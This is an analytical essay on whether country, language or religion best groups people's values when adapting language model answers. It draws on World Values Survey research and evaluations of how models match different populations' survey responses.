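Akaliyski and colleagues find in World Values Survey (WVS) data that individuals' values cluster in concentric circles around a national center. When they average the answers by town or region, nation explains most of the variation among those averages. In five large countries, groups from the same country cluster together, separately from groups in the other countries. Adding ethnicity, language, religion or social background explains negligibly more than nation alone.

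The finding about towns and regions is consistent with a low between-country share among individuals. Suppose that 15% of the variation in individual answers lies between countries, 2% between regions of the same country, and 83% among people in the same region. Averaging the answers of 100 people in each region shrinks the individual part a hundredfold, to 0.83 percentage points, and leaves the other two parts unchanged. Country then accounts for 15/17.83, or 84%, of the variation among regional averages. Knowing the country therefore helps predict a region's average well, but it reduces the typical error in guessing one citizen's answer by only about 8%.

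Averages within a country seem to vary widely in the study by Taras and colleagues and to cluster tightly in this one, probably because the two studies average over different kinds of groups. A region contains nurses, managers and pensioners, and the differences between them largely cancel out in its average, whereas the average for a sample of only managers reflects whatever is distinctive about them.

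The main dispute is whether the variation that averaging cancels is noise. Some of it is. If 40% of the variation in single answers were random error, country's 15% of the total would be 25% of what remained, and the other 75% would be stable disagreement among people in the same country. It may be reasonable for a scholar comparing Sweden with Egypt to average that disagreement away, but for a developer it is most of the problem, because a Swede's wish for a religious reply to a message about grief is a real preference.

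The claim that other groupings add almost nothing also needs care. Nation and religion overlap, and when nation is entered first, all the variation they both explain is attributed to nation. Analysts who compare country with personal traits in the European Social Survey test the claim more directly. A trait that adds little explained variance can still matter a great deal to a small minority.

In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2024), Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, a group that includes all four defenders of "nationology", later distinguished two fields. One compares societies, using dimensions that researchers construct to summarize how nations differ. The other studies how culture shapes individual minds. They argue that the two fields can't use the same methods of validation. If they are right, a national score validated against, say, differences in democracy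 between countries has not been shown to predict what one user wants. It may be a fair guide for a decision that applies to a whole country, such as the default level of formality in a product launched there.

### Countries have moved apart

National averages also change, on some questions enough to make older figures misleading. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tracked answers to 40 questions across seven waves of the WVS, from 1981 to 2022, with 406,185 people in 76 countries. They calculated the standard deviation of the national averages for each question in each wave. The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

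Countries diverged most on tolerance and personal freedom. Between the first wave and the last, the spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. For example, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its most recent, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

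Countries can diverge even when their views move in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and about 2020, so the gap between them grew by half.

The early waves covered far fewer countries than the later ones, so part of the increase could reflect which countries joined the survey. Jackson and Medvedev therefore looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were more distinct in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, so the change in countries surveyed doesn't explain all of the divergence. There was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

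They found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. Country is therefore probably a better guide to people's answers than it was in 1981 on the questions where national averages moved apart most. A 141% increase in the standard deviation means that the variance between countries is nearly six times as large.

Nearby countries have become more alike relative to distant ones. The standardized association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. The association between similar national wealth and similar values was stronger throughout and reached 0.59 in the seventh wave. Neighboring countries with similar incomes may not need to be modeled separately on many questions, even though the gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world has widened.

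### Which countries language models match

Researchers who test language models have largely adopted existing surveys and, with them, the practice of grouping people by country. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, an early and influential example. They took questions from the WVS and Pew surveys and asked a model how someone from a particular country would respond. As Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) recount in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country could lead the model to give stereotyped justifications, so an answer that moves toward a national average doesn't necessarily represent anyone's views accurately.

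Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested ten models, five American and five Chinese, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5. They asked each model to answer Hofstede's 24-item questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries, using 20 languages, and compared the resulting scores with the published national ones. The models' scores varied much less between countries than the published ones did, and most were near the middle of each scale.

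This flattening makes raw accuracy misleading. India had the smallest gap between the models' scores and the published ones, but India is close to the average of the 20 countries anyway, so a model could match it without knowing anything about India. Sukiennik and colleagues correct for this with a ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country

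If both distances are measured in the same way, a model that always gave the global average for every country would score exactly 1. The United States scored 1.99, and the next four countries (Germany, Japan, India and Spain) scored between 1.02 and 1.13. The other 15 scored below 1, from the Philippines at 0.98 down to Bangladesh at 0.59, which means that for those countries the models did worse on average than the global average would have.

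Building a model in a country didn't make it match that country. The Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China, and better than the American models did. Sukiennik and colleagues report a very strong correlation between how well the models match a country and how much of the web is in its main language. But the United States is far ahead of every other country on both measures, and a single extreme case can produce a high correlation. The amount of text may well matter, but the data from these 20 countries isn't enough to establish that it does.

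### How far a stated country moves the answer

Wedgwood and colleagues tested how mentioning a country in the prompt changes the responses of four newer models, including GPT-5.4. They used 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of country and language, such as Jordan in Arabic and Mexico in Spanish. The prompts mentioned the country in one of three ways: the user said "I am from Jordan", told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how someone from Jordan would answer.

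They measured how far the answer moved from the model's answer to the plain question in English, and how much closer it came to the survey answers of people in the country. Both measures use a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number on the second means that the answer moved away from the survey answers.

| Model | User states own country: moved / closer | Model plays a person from there: moved / closer | Model predicts a person from there: moved / closer |
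|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

The answers moved a good deal, but most of that movement brought them no closer to those of the country's residents. When a user told GPT-5.4 where they were from, its answers shifted by 0.166 but ended up only 0.007 closer. Much of that shift came with the translation, since asking the question in the local language without naming a country moved the answers by 0.137. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and for GPT-5.4 it closed about a fifth of the original gap. Gemini scored slightly higher, but it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for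 GPT-5.4.

A model isn't obviously at fault if its answers change only slightly when users mention their country. Someone who says they are from Jordan and then asks about divorce hasn't asked for the typical Jordanian opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model should give it. Their results show that a model can predict a country's opinions fairly well but make little use of that information when talking to someone from there. Testing a model's predictions would therefore overstate how well it adapts to its users.

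The models did best on the topics where countries differ most in surveys. Religion gave the clearest gains in all four models, and questions about belief in God and its importance were among those that improved most. Trust in institutions and views on democracy were harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in institutions among Indians than they report, and it missed the unusually high trust reported in China. The models' predictions seem to reflect a country's broad reputation better than its politics.

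Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest improvements, while Great Britain, Canada and the United States were among those with the smallest. For GPT-5.4, a prediction prompt brought answers only 0.025 closer to those of Americans. Wedgwood and colleagues measure improvement over the model's ordinary answers in English, which is not what Sukiennik and colleagues measured when they found an American lead, so the two results need not conflict. When a country's answers differ from the model's ordinary ones only slightly and on a few scattered topics, naming the country has less to correct and more chances to overshoot. Qwen's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were all worse than its ordinary answers.

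Models built for a particular language had no general advantage. On the Arabic questions, predictions from Jais, an Arabic-centered model, moved away from the survey answers by 0.022, while all four general models moved closer. But Jais is much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show what local training could achieve at the same scale.

These scores are limited because Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer for each combination of model, prompt, country and question, and compared it with the full distribution of human answers. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes/no question, the closest a single answer can get is a distance of 0.4, by matching the 60%. Part of the gap that remains after naming a country therefore reflects disagreement among its residents, which no single answer could match. A model would get the best possible score on yes/no questions by always giving the national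 majority's answer.

### Who a national average leaves out

A country split between two extremes can have a middling average that describes hardly anyone, and a chatbot that takes the middling view suits neither side. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens disagree more tend to have averages closer to those of the rest of the world. They give India and South Africa as examples of countries that may be divided internally yet resemble other countries on average. This casts some doubt on any finding that a model "matches" such a country. The models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested came closest to India in raw distance, but they could have done so by giving middling answers that few Indians would give.

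Some of the disagreement that grouping by country hides is between regions. Borders don't always enclose people with a common history. Taras and colleagues cite Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighboring colonies for administrative convenience. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that India's regions also differ widely. Splitting a country by region helps only where opinion differs by region. Taras and colleagues argue that lawyers and construction workers in the same city may differ more in their work values than lawyers in Manhattan and Shanghai do, though they offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

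A national average can hide a minority's preferences even if the survey reaches that minority. The religious minority imagined earlier, 2% of the population with 90% wanting a religious reply, raises the national figure only from 30% to 31%, which gives a developer no reason to suspect that the minority exists. Surveys can also miss minorities. Jackson and Medvedev warn that the WVS may sometimes neglect indigenous populations. If it does, no later weighting or splitting of the data can supply the missing answers.

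For migrants, it isn't clear which country to use. A woman who grew up in Morocco and has lived in France for twenty years might tell a chatbot that she is from Morocco. The WVS would count her among the residents of France. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, the target for "I am from Morocco" is the opinion of people who live in Morocco now, which may be very different from hers. Country of birth, citizenship and country of residence group people differently, and a developer can't tell from a single field labeled "country" which one a user had in mind.

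Grouping by country also disadvantages people in large countries. When Sukiennik and colleagues compute a global average over 20 countries, India and Portugal count equally, although India has well over a hundred times as many people. A group that makes up 5% of India's population has around 70 million members, several times the population of Portugal, but no score of its own. Weighting countries by population would give India more influence on the average, but India would still have a single score. That score may not even cover the whole country. Wedgwood and colleagues, for example, compared the models' answers for India with those of respondents interviewed in Hindi, and the answers for Canada with those of respondents interviewed in French.

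## Grouping people by language

A developer can tell a user's language from their messages, but has to guess their religion or politics unless the user mentions them. Nationality is often missing too. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, use language as a proxy for culture because real users seldom say where they are from, so they treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes language as the dominant proxy for culture in research on multilingual models, more out of necessity than by design.

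Developers may group people by language without deciding to. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the cultural context of models' answers to everyday questions varied with the language of the question, such as English, Hindi or Swahili. For some decisions, language is plainly the right unit. For example, a chatbot has to choose between *tu* and *vous* when writing in French but has no such choice in English. It is harder to know whether someone's views on divorce or God can also be inferred from their language.

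### How much language groups disagree

*Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) is the closest large study, though it is about ethnicity, which it defines partly by language. It uses World Values Survey (WVS) and European Values Study answers from 76 countries. Measured by FST, 7.4% of the variation in values lay between countries, about six times the average of 1.2% between ethnic groups within a country. Even in India, where the ethnic share was highest, it was below 7.4%.

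For each country, Desmet and colleagues grouped respondents by either ethnic group or the language spoken at home, whichever produced groups closer to those in two standard classifications. In Zambia, more than 99% of respondents were Black, so race distinguished hardly anyone, and the researchers used the 18 home languages instead. The largest language group, Bemba, accounted for 37% of respondents. In Venezuela, everyone reported speaking Spanish, so the researchers used racial categories. The 1.2% therefore reflects other divisions as well as linguistic ones. If Venezuelans were grouped only by language, the country's share would be zero because there would be only one group.

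The comparison somewhat favors countries, because there are 76 of them and far fewer ethnic groups within each. The ethnic share also stays small where one group makes up nearly the whole population, however different the minorities are. But chance inflates the ethnic share. Dividing 1,500 respondents into ten groups at random would produce a share of about 0.6%, half the reported average.

Some of the differences are real, though. After allowing for age, sex, education and income, Desmet and colleagues found that ethnicity was a statistically significant predictor of answers to 43% of questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 62% in sub-Saharan Africa, but 17% in Latin America. Still, knowing someone's ethnicity barely helped predict their answers. The other four traits together explained 2.7% of the variation, and adding ethnicity raised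 this to 4.1%.

The number of groups in a country is also a poor predictor of how much its people disagree. Pakistan and Egypt are ethnically diverse but fairly uniform in their values, while Germany and South Korea are the reverse. Across all 76 countries, the correlation between ethnic diversity and diversity of values was −0.03.

### Small differences and civil conflict

The link between FST and civil conflict mentioned earlier comes from this research. Desmet and colleagues assume that people feel antagonism toward the rest of society when their view is less common there than in their own ethnic group. For example, a woman who trusts strangers, as half of her ethnic group does, would feel antagonism if only 20% of people in the rest of society shared her view, but not if 60% did. Averaging this antagonism over people and questions gives an index of how far ethnicity and values overlap,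 and this index is almost perfectly correlated with FST.

Countries in their data were in civil conflict about 14% of the time, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the overlap was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in that figure. Countries whose people disagreed more in general had, if anything, less conflict. The published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), adds that countries with more overlap are also worse at providing public goods.

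Fighting may instead have driven the groups' values apart, since the conflicts date from 1945 to 1999 and the surveys from 1981 to 2008. Desmet and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions on which the level of disagreement had been stable, then only conflicts after 1970, and then only those conflicts and respondents born before 1950. The association held each time, though it was weaker in the first test. These results make the reverse explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because people born before 1950 could also have changed their views during a war.

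A division between groups can be dangerous even when it accounts for only a small share of people's disagreement. A developer who ranked ways of grouping people by that share would drop ethnicity, at 1.2%, and might therefore drop the division along which a country's people have fought.

Such a division might also be a reason not to adapt answers to a group. If two language communities disagree about which language schools should use, a chatbot that follows the typical opinion among each language's speakers will tell both sides they are right.

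### Whether changing the language brings answers closer

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether asking a model a question in a population's language brings its answer closer to that population's views. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report the best-known negative result in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They had an Anthropic model translate survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The model's answers did not become more like those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, it still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

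In one example, the question was whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests. In Turkey, 57% of respondents said the government should be able to prevent this. The model gave the majority's answer when Durmus and colleagues asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, but it defended free speech when they asked the question in Turkish.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) got the opposite result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight models to estimate the percentage of people choosing each option on 144 WVS questions, using the survey's own translations. The tests covered ten countries and three kinds of prompt: one that mentioned no country, one that told the model to pretend to be from the country, and one that also gave five examples of real survey results. In over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country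 and prompt, switching from English to the local language brought the estimates closer to the country's actual answers.

The 82% counts improvements of any size. The scores for China and Germany show how large they were (1 would be a perfect match):

| Prompt | China: average of eight models | China: GPT-5 | Germany: average of eight models | Germany: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
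| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, model plays a person from there | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, model plays a person from there | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, writing the prompt in the local language and naming the country each closed about an eighth of the gap between the models' estimates and a perfect match. But for GPT-5, the newest of the eight models, naming the country helped far more, and once the prompt named it, using the local language added almost nothing.

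Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found much the same with ten models and 11 languages. Stating a cultural perspective in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to people's values than prompting in the matching language did, and doing both worked no better than stating the perspective in English.

The tests by Wedgwood and colleagues make it unlikely that Durmus and colleagues got a negative result only because their model was old. With no country in the prompt, translation moved three models' answers further from those of people interviewed in the target language (GPT-5.4 by 0.005, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.010 and Qwen3-235B by 0.034) and moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 0.012 closer. These results may differ from those of Liu and colleagues partly because the tasks differed. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer, which is what a user who asks for advice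 usually gets, instead of a set of percentages. A model could estimate percentages slightly better in Chinese without choosing a more typical answer.

A better command of a language does not reliably bring a model's values closer to those of the people who speak it. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models to imagine surveying people on various topics in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched actual survey data better, but OpenAI's models showed no such pattern outside English. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' judgments on moral dilemmas also had only sparse and inconsistent links to the values of each language's speakers.

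### Language against a stated country

An Arabic prompt that also says "I am from Egypt" gives a model two signals at once. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated them by putting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a family is pressing the user to marry someone for whom the user feels nothing. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The averages for nine countries outside the United States were:

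| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 3.94 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |

An English prompt that named no country, used only as an American baseline, scored 4.23. Naming the country therefore changed the advice more than changing the language did, and in prompts that named the country, the language made almost no difference on average.

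The models behind that average differed. With the country stated, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. If models really do react to language in opposite ways, a developer can't assume that what worked for one will work for another. But the evidence is weak. The study used only ten dilemmas, translated with Google Translate. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as Claude's about 2% of the time and one as large as Gemini's about 3% of the time, and testing three models makes it more likely that at least one will show such a difference by chance.

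Jeripity Venkata also concludes that the advice was more individualist than local values, but that comparison looks unreliable. Wedgwood and colleagues classify the survey item used for views on women's careers as a measure of trust in institutions, and they place the item used for divorce under traditional authority. The comparison between language and country doesn't depend on these items.

In these results, language does not consistently work better when it points to a single country. In the audit, Hindi alone gave a score of 3.15, close to the 3.05 for English with India stated, while Spanish alone gave 4.05, compared with 3.50 for English with Mexico stated. Japanese points to Japan about as clearly as any language points to a country, but it behaved like Spanish, with 3.90 for the language alone and 3.50 for the stated country. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models judge emotional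 reactions in different cultures, has the reverse pattern for Hindi and Spanish. Adding the country to a prompt in the local language improved GPT-4's accuracy by 21% in Hindi and by only 1% in Spanish.

So ambiguity about the country can't be the whole problem. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, argue that models have the local knowledge but often give English-centric answers unless the prompt states the cultural context. They call the difference in performance with and without that context the explicit-implicit localization gap. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compares the answers a system called JEV gave with no description of the person answering to those it gave for Americans and for Saudis. The answers without a description were closer to the American ones in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up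 and language. In the exception, one of the Arabic set-ups, they fell about midway between the two.

### One language, many countries

Researchers who compare a model's answers in a given language with survey data have to decide whose survey responses to use. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in a village in southern Mexico or someone who is ill in Argentina. These people speak largely the same language, but their health systems and beliefs about illness differ.

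Some researchers assign each language a country. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) prompts the model to act as an expert from the United States for English, Spain for Spanish and Brazil for Portuguese. For Arabic, the expert comes from "Arabic-speaking countries". These choices follow no single principle, because the paper pairs Spanish with the country where it originated, though Mexico has far more speakers, but pairs Portuguese with the country that has the most speakers. A model that follows these prompts would judge an answer for a Mexican user by the values of Spain.

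Some researchers choose languages whose speakers mostly live in one country or a small region. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) uses 13 languages, including Greek, Turkish and Korean, that earlier researchers selected partly for this reason. The list still includes Bengali, which is the first language of most people in Bangladesh and of nearly 100 million people in India.

Liu and colleagues kept only countries where the WVS had used a single questionnaire language, which excluded Singapore, for example. They tested three of the 12 Spanish-speaking countries and one country for each of the other languages, and did not test English, Arabic or Hindi as the language of a population. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but the 82% therefore comes from places where language and country match unusually well, and it may not hold for a Kenyan writing in English.

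Wedgwood and colleagues split English among Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Arabic and Spanish among three countries each. The models' predictions for Kenya were among the more successful, unlike those for Great Britain. All these prompts were in English, so the models couldn't have used the language to determine which adjustment to make.

Pooling all speakers of a language, instead of choosing one country, gives the most weight to the country with the most speakers. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a population-weighted average for Portuguese speakers is very nearly the Brazilian average. Grouping by country would give Portugal its own score.

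### Many languages, one person

Hindi is the first language of fewer than half of India's people, yet both Jeripity Venkata and Wedgwood and colleagues represent the country through Hindi. This leaves speakers of Tamil, Telugu or Bengali out of the results for India, even though Desmet and colleagues found the largest differences in values between groups there. Separating people by language within each country would show results for these groups, and for Swedish speakers in Finland. This is the best case for using language alongside country.

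Many people also use more than one language. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, where the official languages are Luxembourgish, French and German. Legal matters require French, and elsewhere the choice depends on the setting and the listener. A resident might therefore ask a chatbot about a contract in French and about a family quarrel in Luxembourgish. Grouping by the language of the message sorts messages rather than people, so it would put her in two groups on the same day even though her values hadn't changed.

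A developer could instead ask users for their first language or the language they speak at home, as some surveys do, but would then lose the main advantage of grouping by language, which is not having to ask. The difference between the language people write in and their first language matters most for speakers of small languages. If a chatbot works badly in Wolof, its Senegalese users have good reason to write in French, and the developer's records will then group them with users from France.

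## Grouping people by religion

Christianity and Islam each have followers on several continents and among speakers of hundreds of languages, so grouping people by religion cuts across both country and language. A Senegalese Muslim who writes to a chatbot in French would be grouped with Muslims in Indonesia instead of with other French speakers in Lyon. However, developers rarely know a user's religion, because most messages don't reveal it. Surveys do collect this information, but they can record three different things, which can conflict for the same person.

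### Denomination, religiosity and heritage

Denomination is the tradition a person claims, such as Catholic or Sunni Muslim. Religiosity is how religious the person is, whatever the tradition. *Does Religion Hinder Creativity?* measures it with four World Values Survey (WVS) questions: how often people attend services, how important God is to them, how important religion is to them, and whether they think children should learn religious faith. Religious heritage is the tradition that dominated a country's history. A Danish atheist has no denomination and little religiosity, but she grew up with holidays, schools and laws that centuries of Lutheranism helped shape.

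A country's religious heritage doesn't determine how religious it is today. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* contrasts very religious Poland with strongly secular Czechia, though both have a largely Catholic past. *Cultural Religiosity* (Gebauer and Sedikides, 2021) treats a society's overall religiosity as a powerful and neglected dimension of culture.

Denomination is also a limited guide to religiosity. Czymara and Eisentraut (2020), in *A Threat to the Occident?*, compared three groups in Belgium, France, Germany and Sweden: Muslim immigrants and their children, Christians with no migration background, and non-religious people with no migration background. On a scale from 0 to 10, members of these groups rated their own religiosity at 7.5, 5.8 and 2.3 on average. But the published averages and standard deviations imply that only about 36% of the variation in religiosity is between the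 groups, and the rest is among people in the same group.

Religiosity is harder than denomination to compare across countries. *Dimensionality and factorial invariance of religiosity among Christians and the religiously unaffiliated* tested whether one set of questions measured religiosity in the same way in countries of Christian tradition. The model fitted acceptably only after the researchers removed many countries, including highly religious ones such as Ireland and the Philippines, which left fourteen.

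### Fellow believers and fellow citizens

White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, tested whether followers of one religion resemble each other across borders. They used WVS answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries, collected from 2005 to 2019 according to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* (2021). They applied cultural FST to religious groups within and between countries instead of whole nations, then examined how the distance between people depended on country, religious tradition and level of commitment.

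People who shared a religious tradition and level of commitment were more alike than people who didn't, both within a country and across borders. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A*, White gives the example of Buddhists in Thailand, who to some degree share cultural traits with Buddhists in China. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out openly religious questions, so it didn't arise just because believers everywhere say that they believe. It also persisted after controls for demographic traits, geographic and linguistic distance, and government restrictions on religion. Within a world religion, the distances between denominations also reflected their shared historical descent.

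People's level of religious commitment provided information that their tradition alone did not. People who don't call themselves religious and seldom attend services resembled each other across countries and differed from the highly religious. A lapsed Catholic in Chile may therefore share something with a lapsed Lutheran in Finland that neither shares with devout members of their own churches.

According to LSE, Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people in many respects, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship ancestors were very different. Geography may explain some of this contrast, because most Hindus live in India and many non-religious people live in historically Christian or Buddhist countries.

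White and colleagues also found that country predicted people's answers better than religion did. Co-author Ara Norenzayan told UBC Psychology that the cultural gap between people from two countries is far wider than the gap between people of two religions.

The result agrees with Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker, who argued in 2000 that religious groups within one society differ less from each other than societies do. In their account, a historically dominant church shaped a country's institutions, and schools and mass media now pass that culture on to nearly everyone, including people of other faiths or none. Dutch Catholics would then resemble Dutch Protestants more than they resemble Spanish Catholics. In *Cross-National Interaction and Cultural Similarity* (2010), Bonikowski built on this work by studying how historical legacies, economic development and contact between countries affect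 the similarity of 19 national populations.

An invented example shows how religion can unite people across borders and still matter less than country. Suppose that 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B trust strangers, whatever their religion. Suppose also that 60% of Catholics and 40% of Protestants object to divorce, whatever their country. The distances between equal-sized groups, measured by FST, are:

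| Groups compared | Trust | Divorce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics and Protestants in the same country | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Catholics in A and Catholics in B | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Catholics in A and Protestants in B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

White and colleagues report that Catholics in one country resemble Catholics in another more than they resemble Protestants in that other country. Inglehart and Baker claimed that Catholics resemble Protestants in their own country even more than they resemble Catholics abroad. A developer who could use only one label would do better with country on average, but country would not help with a question about divorce.

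Some of country's lead over denomination also comes from religion. If Lutheranism helped make Danish atheists and Danish Lutherans alike, an analysis that compares country with denomination counts their similarity as an effect of country.

Even among people of the same denomination, the importance of religion varies between countries. In *Religion and global cultural diversity*, Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues combined the WVS with the European Values Study and compared what people in 117 countries consider important. The importance of religion varied between countries 5–10 times more than the importance of family, politics or work. It still varied the most after the researchers removed the average differences between denominations.

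### Muslims, Christians and non-religious people in Western Europe

Czymara and Eisentraut examined the values of their three groups using data from the first eight rounds of the European Social Survey (ESS). Of the 53,674 respondents, 1,786 were Muslims. The averages below show how much respondents saw themselves in the survey's short portraits, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Each cell lists the averages for Muslims, Christians and non-religious people, in that order.

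| What matters to the person in the portrait | Belgium | France | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following religious or family customs | 5.08 / 4.72 / 3.92 | 4.80 / 4.25 / 3.03 | 4.94 / 4.41 / 3.66 | 4.75 / 4.35 / 3.64 |
| Following rules at all times | 4.23 / 4.03 / 3.61 | 3.44 / 3.26 / 2.94 | 3.98 / 3.66 / 3.45 | 4.31 / 3.80 / 3.55 |
| Equal treatment for everyone | 5.14 / 4.97 / 4.93 | 5.35 / 5.07 / 5.17 | 5.17 / 4.92 / 4.92 | 5.53 / 4.99 / 4.95 |
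| Having a good time | 4.33 / 4.30 / 4.51 | 3.92 / 3.67 / 3.98 | 3.87 / 3.73 / 3.98 | 4.73 / 4.20 / 4.30 |

In all four countries, Muslims gave the most weight to customs and rules, followed by Christians and then non-religious people. The gap on customs should be interpreted with some care because the portrait used to measure it mentions religion, so it can't mean quite the same thing to someone who has none. Czymara and Eisentraut allowed for this in their statistical model.

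Muslims also scored highest on equal treatment. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that religious people tend to care less about universal concerns. They suggest that experience of discrimination might explain the result, but they couldn't test this. A developer who assumes that traditional users care less about equality would misjudge many of these people.

Country matters here too. French Muslims gave less weight to following rules (3.44) than non-religious people in Belgium (3.61) or Sweden (3.55), and about as much as non-religious Germans (3.45), but a harsher French translation could produce the same pattern. The gap between groups also varied by country. In the statistical model, Muslims gave more weight to security than non-religious people did, by 1.04 in Sweden but only 0.28 in Germany.

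Much of the difference between Muslims and the others may come from religiosity. When Czymara and Eisentraut held religiosity constant, the gaps in tradition and conformity were no longer statistically significant in Belgium, France or Germany, and in Sweden the gap with Christians reversed. They advise caution because these more complex models fitted the data less well. Age accounts for some of the rest. The Muslims averaged 35 years old and the Christians 54, and after adjustment for age and education, the Muslims no longer showed more interest in enjoyment than the Christians.

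The study can't separate being Muslim from having a migrant background, because the ESS includes very few Muslims without one. It may also understate the gaps, since less integrated Muslims were probably less likely to take part.

### Requests for which religion matters

Religious traditions have detailed teachings on sex, marriage, bringing up children and death, but very few on routine tasks such as formatting a spreadsheet. Sexuality and religion also had the largest between-country shares in the analysis by Palikot and colleagues. The similarity that White and colleagues found also extends to attitudes about finance, politics and law, but requests about those subjects are less likely to involve a rule the user feels bound to obey.

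A person's exact denomination can matter for funerals and medical care. Muslims and Orthodox Jews traditionally bury their dead quickly and reject cremation, while most Hindus cremate theirs. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Catholic teaching forbids euthanasia but allows a dying patient to refuse burdensome treatment. If a user asks what to discuss with her father's doctors, advice that ignores these rules could leave out the decision her family finds hardest.

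For a question about divorce or an adult child's partner, how religious people are may predict their preferences better than which religion they belong to. A devout Catholic and a devout Muslim might both want advice that treats marriage as a sacred commitment, while less observant members of either religion might find such advice intrusive.

### How language models treat religious groups

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion when a user hasn't. They put 150 questions to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The questions covered topics such as forgiveness, depression and saving a marriage after infidelity. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 27, checked every answer, including its own, for any reference to a religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, only about 8% of answers contained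 one.

The researchers also surveyed 1,125 Americans about a larger pool of 343 questions. Participants imagined a conversation between two ordinary people and rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion. The average rating was close to "maybe" and varied little by topic. More religious participants expected more religious content, though non-religious ones also gave moderate ratings. Across questions, people's expectations correlated only weakly (0.26) with what the models did.

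The 8% figure overstates the neglect across the full pool, because Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models. The scoring was also stricter than the stated rule in at least one case, where an answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" counted as having no religious content. People can also expect a reference to religion without wanting one. Participants had high expectations of religious content even for "How old is the universe?", but some may prefer a chatbot that just gives the number.

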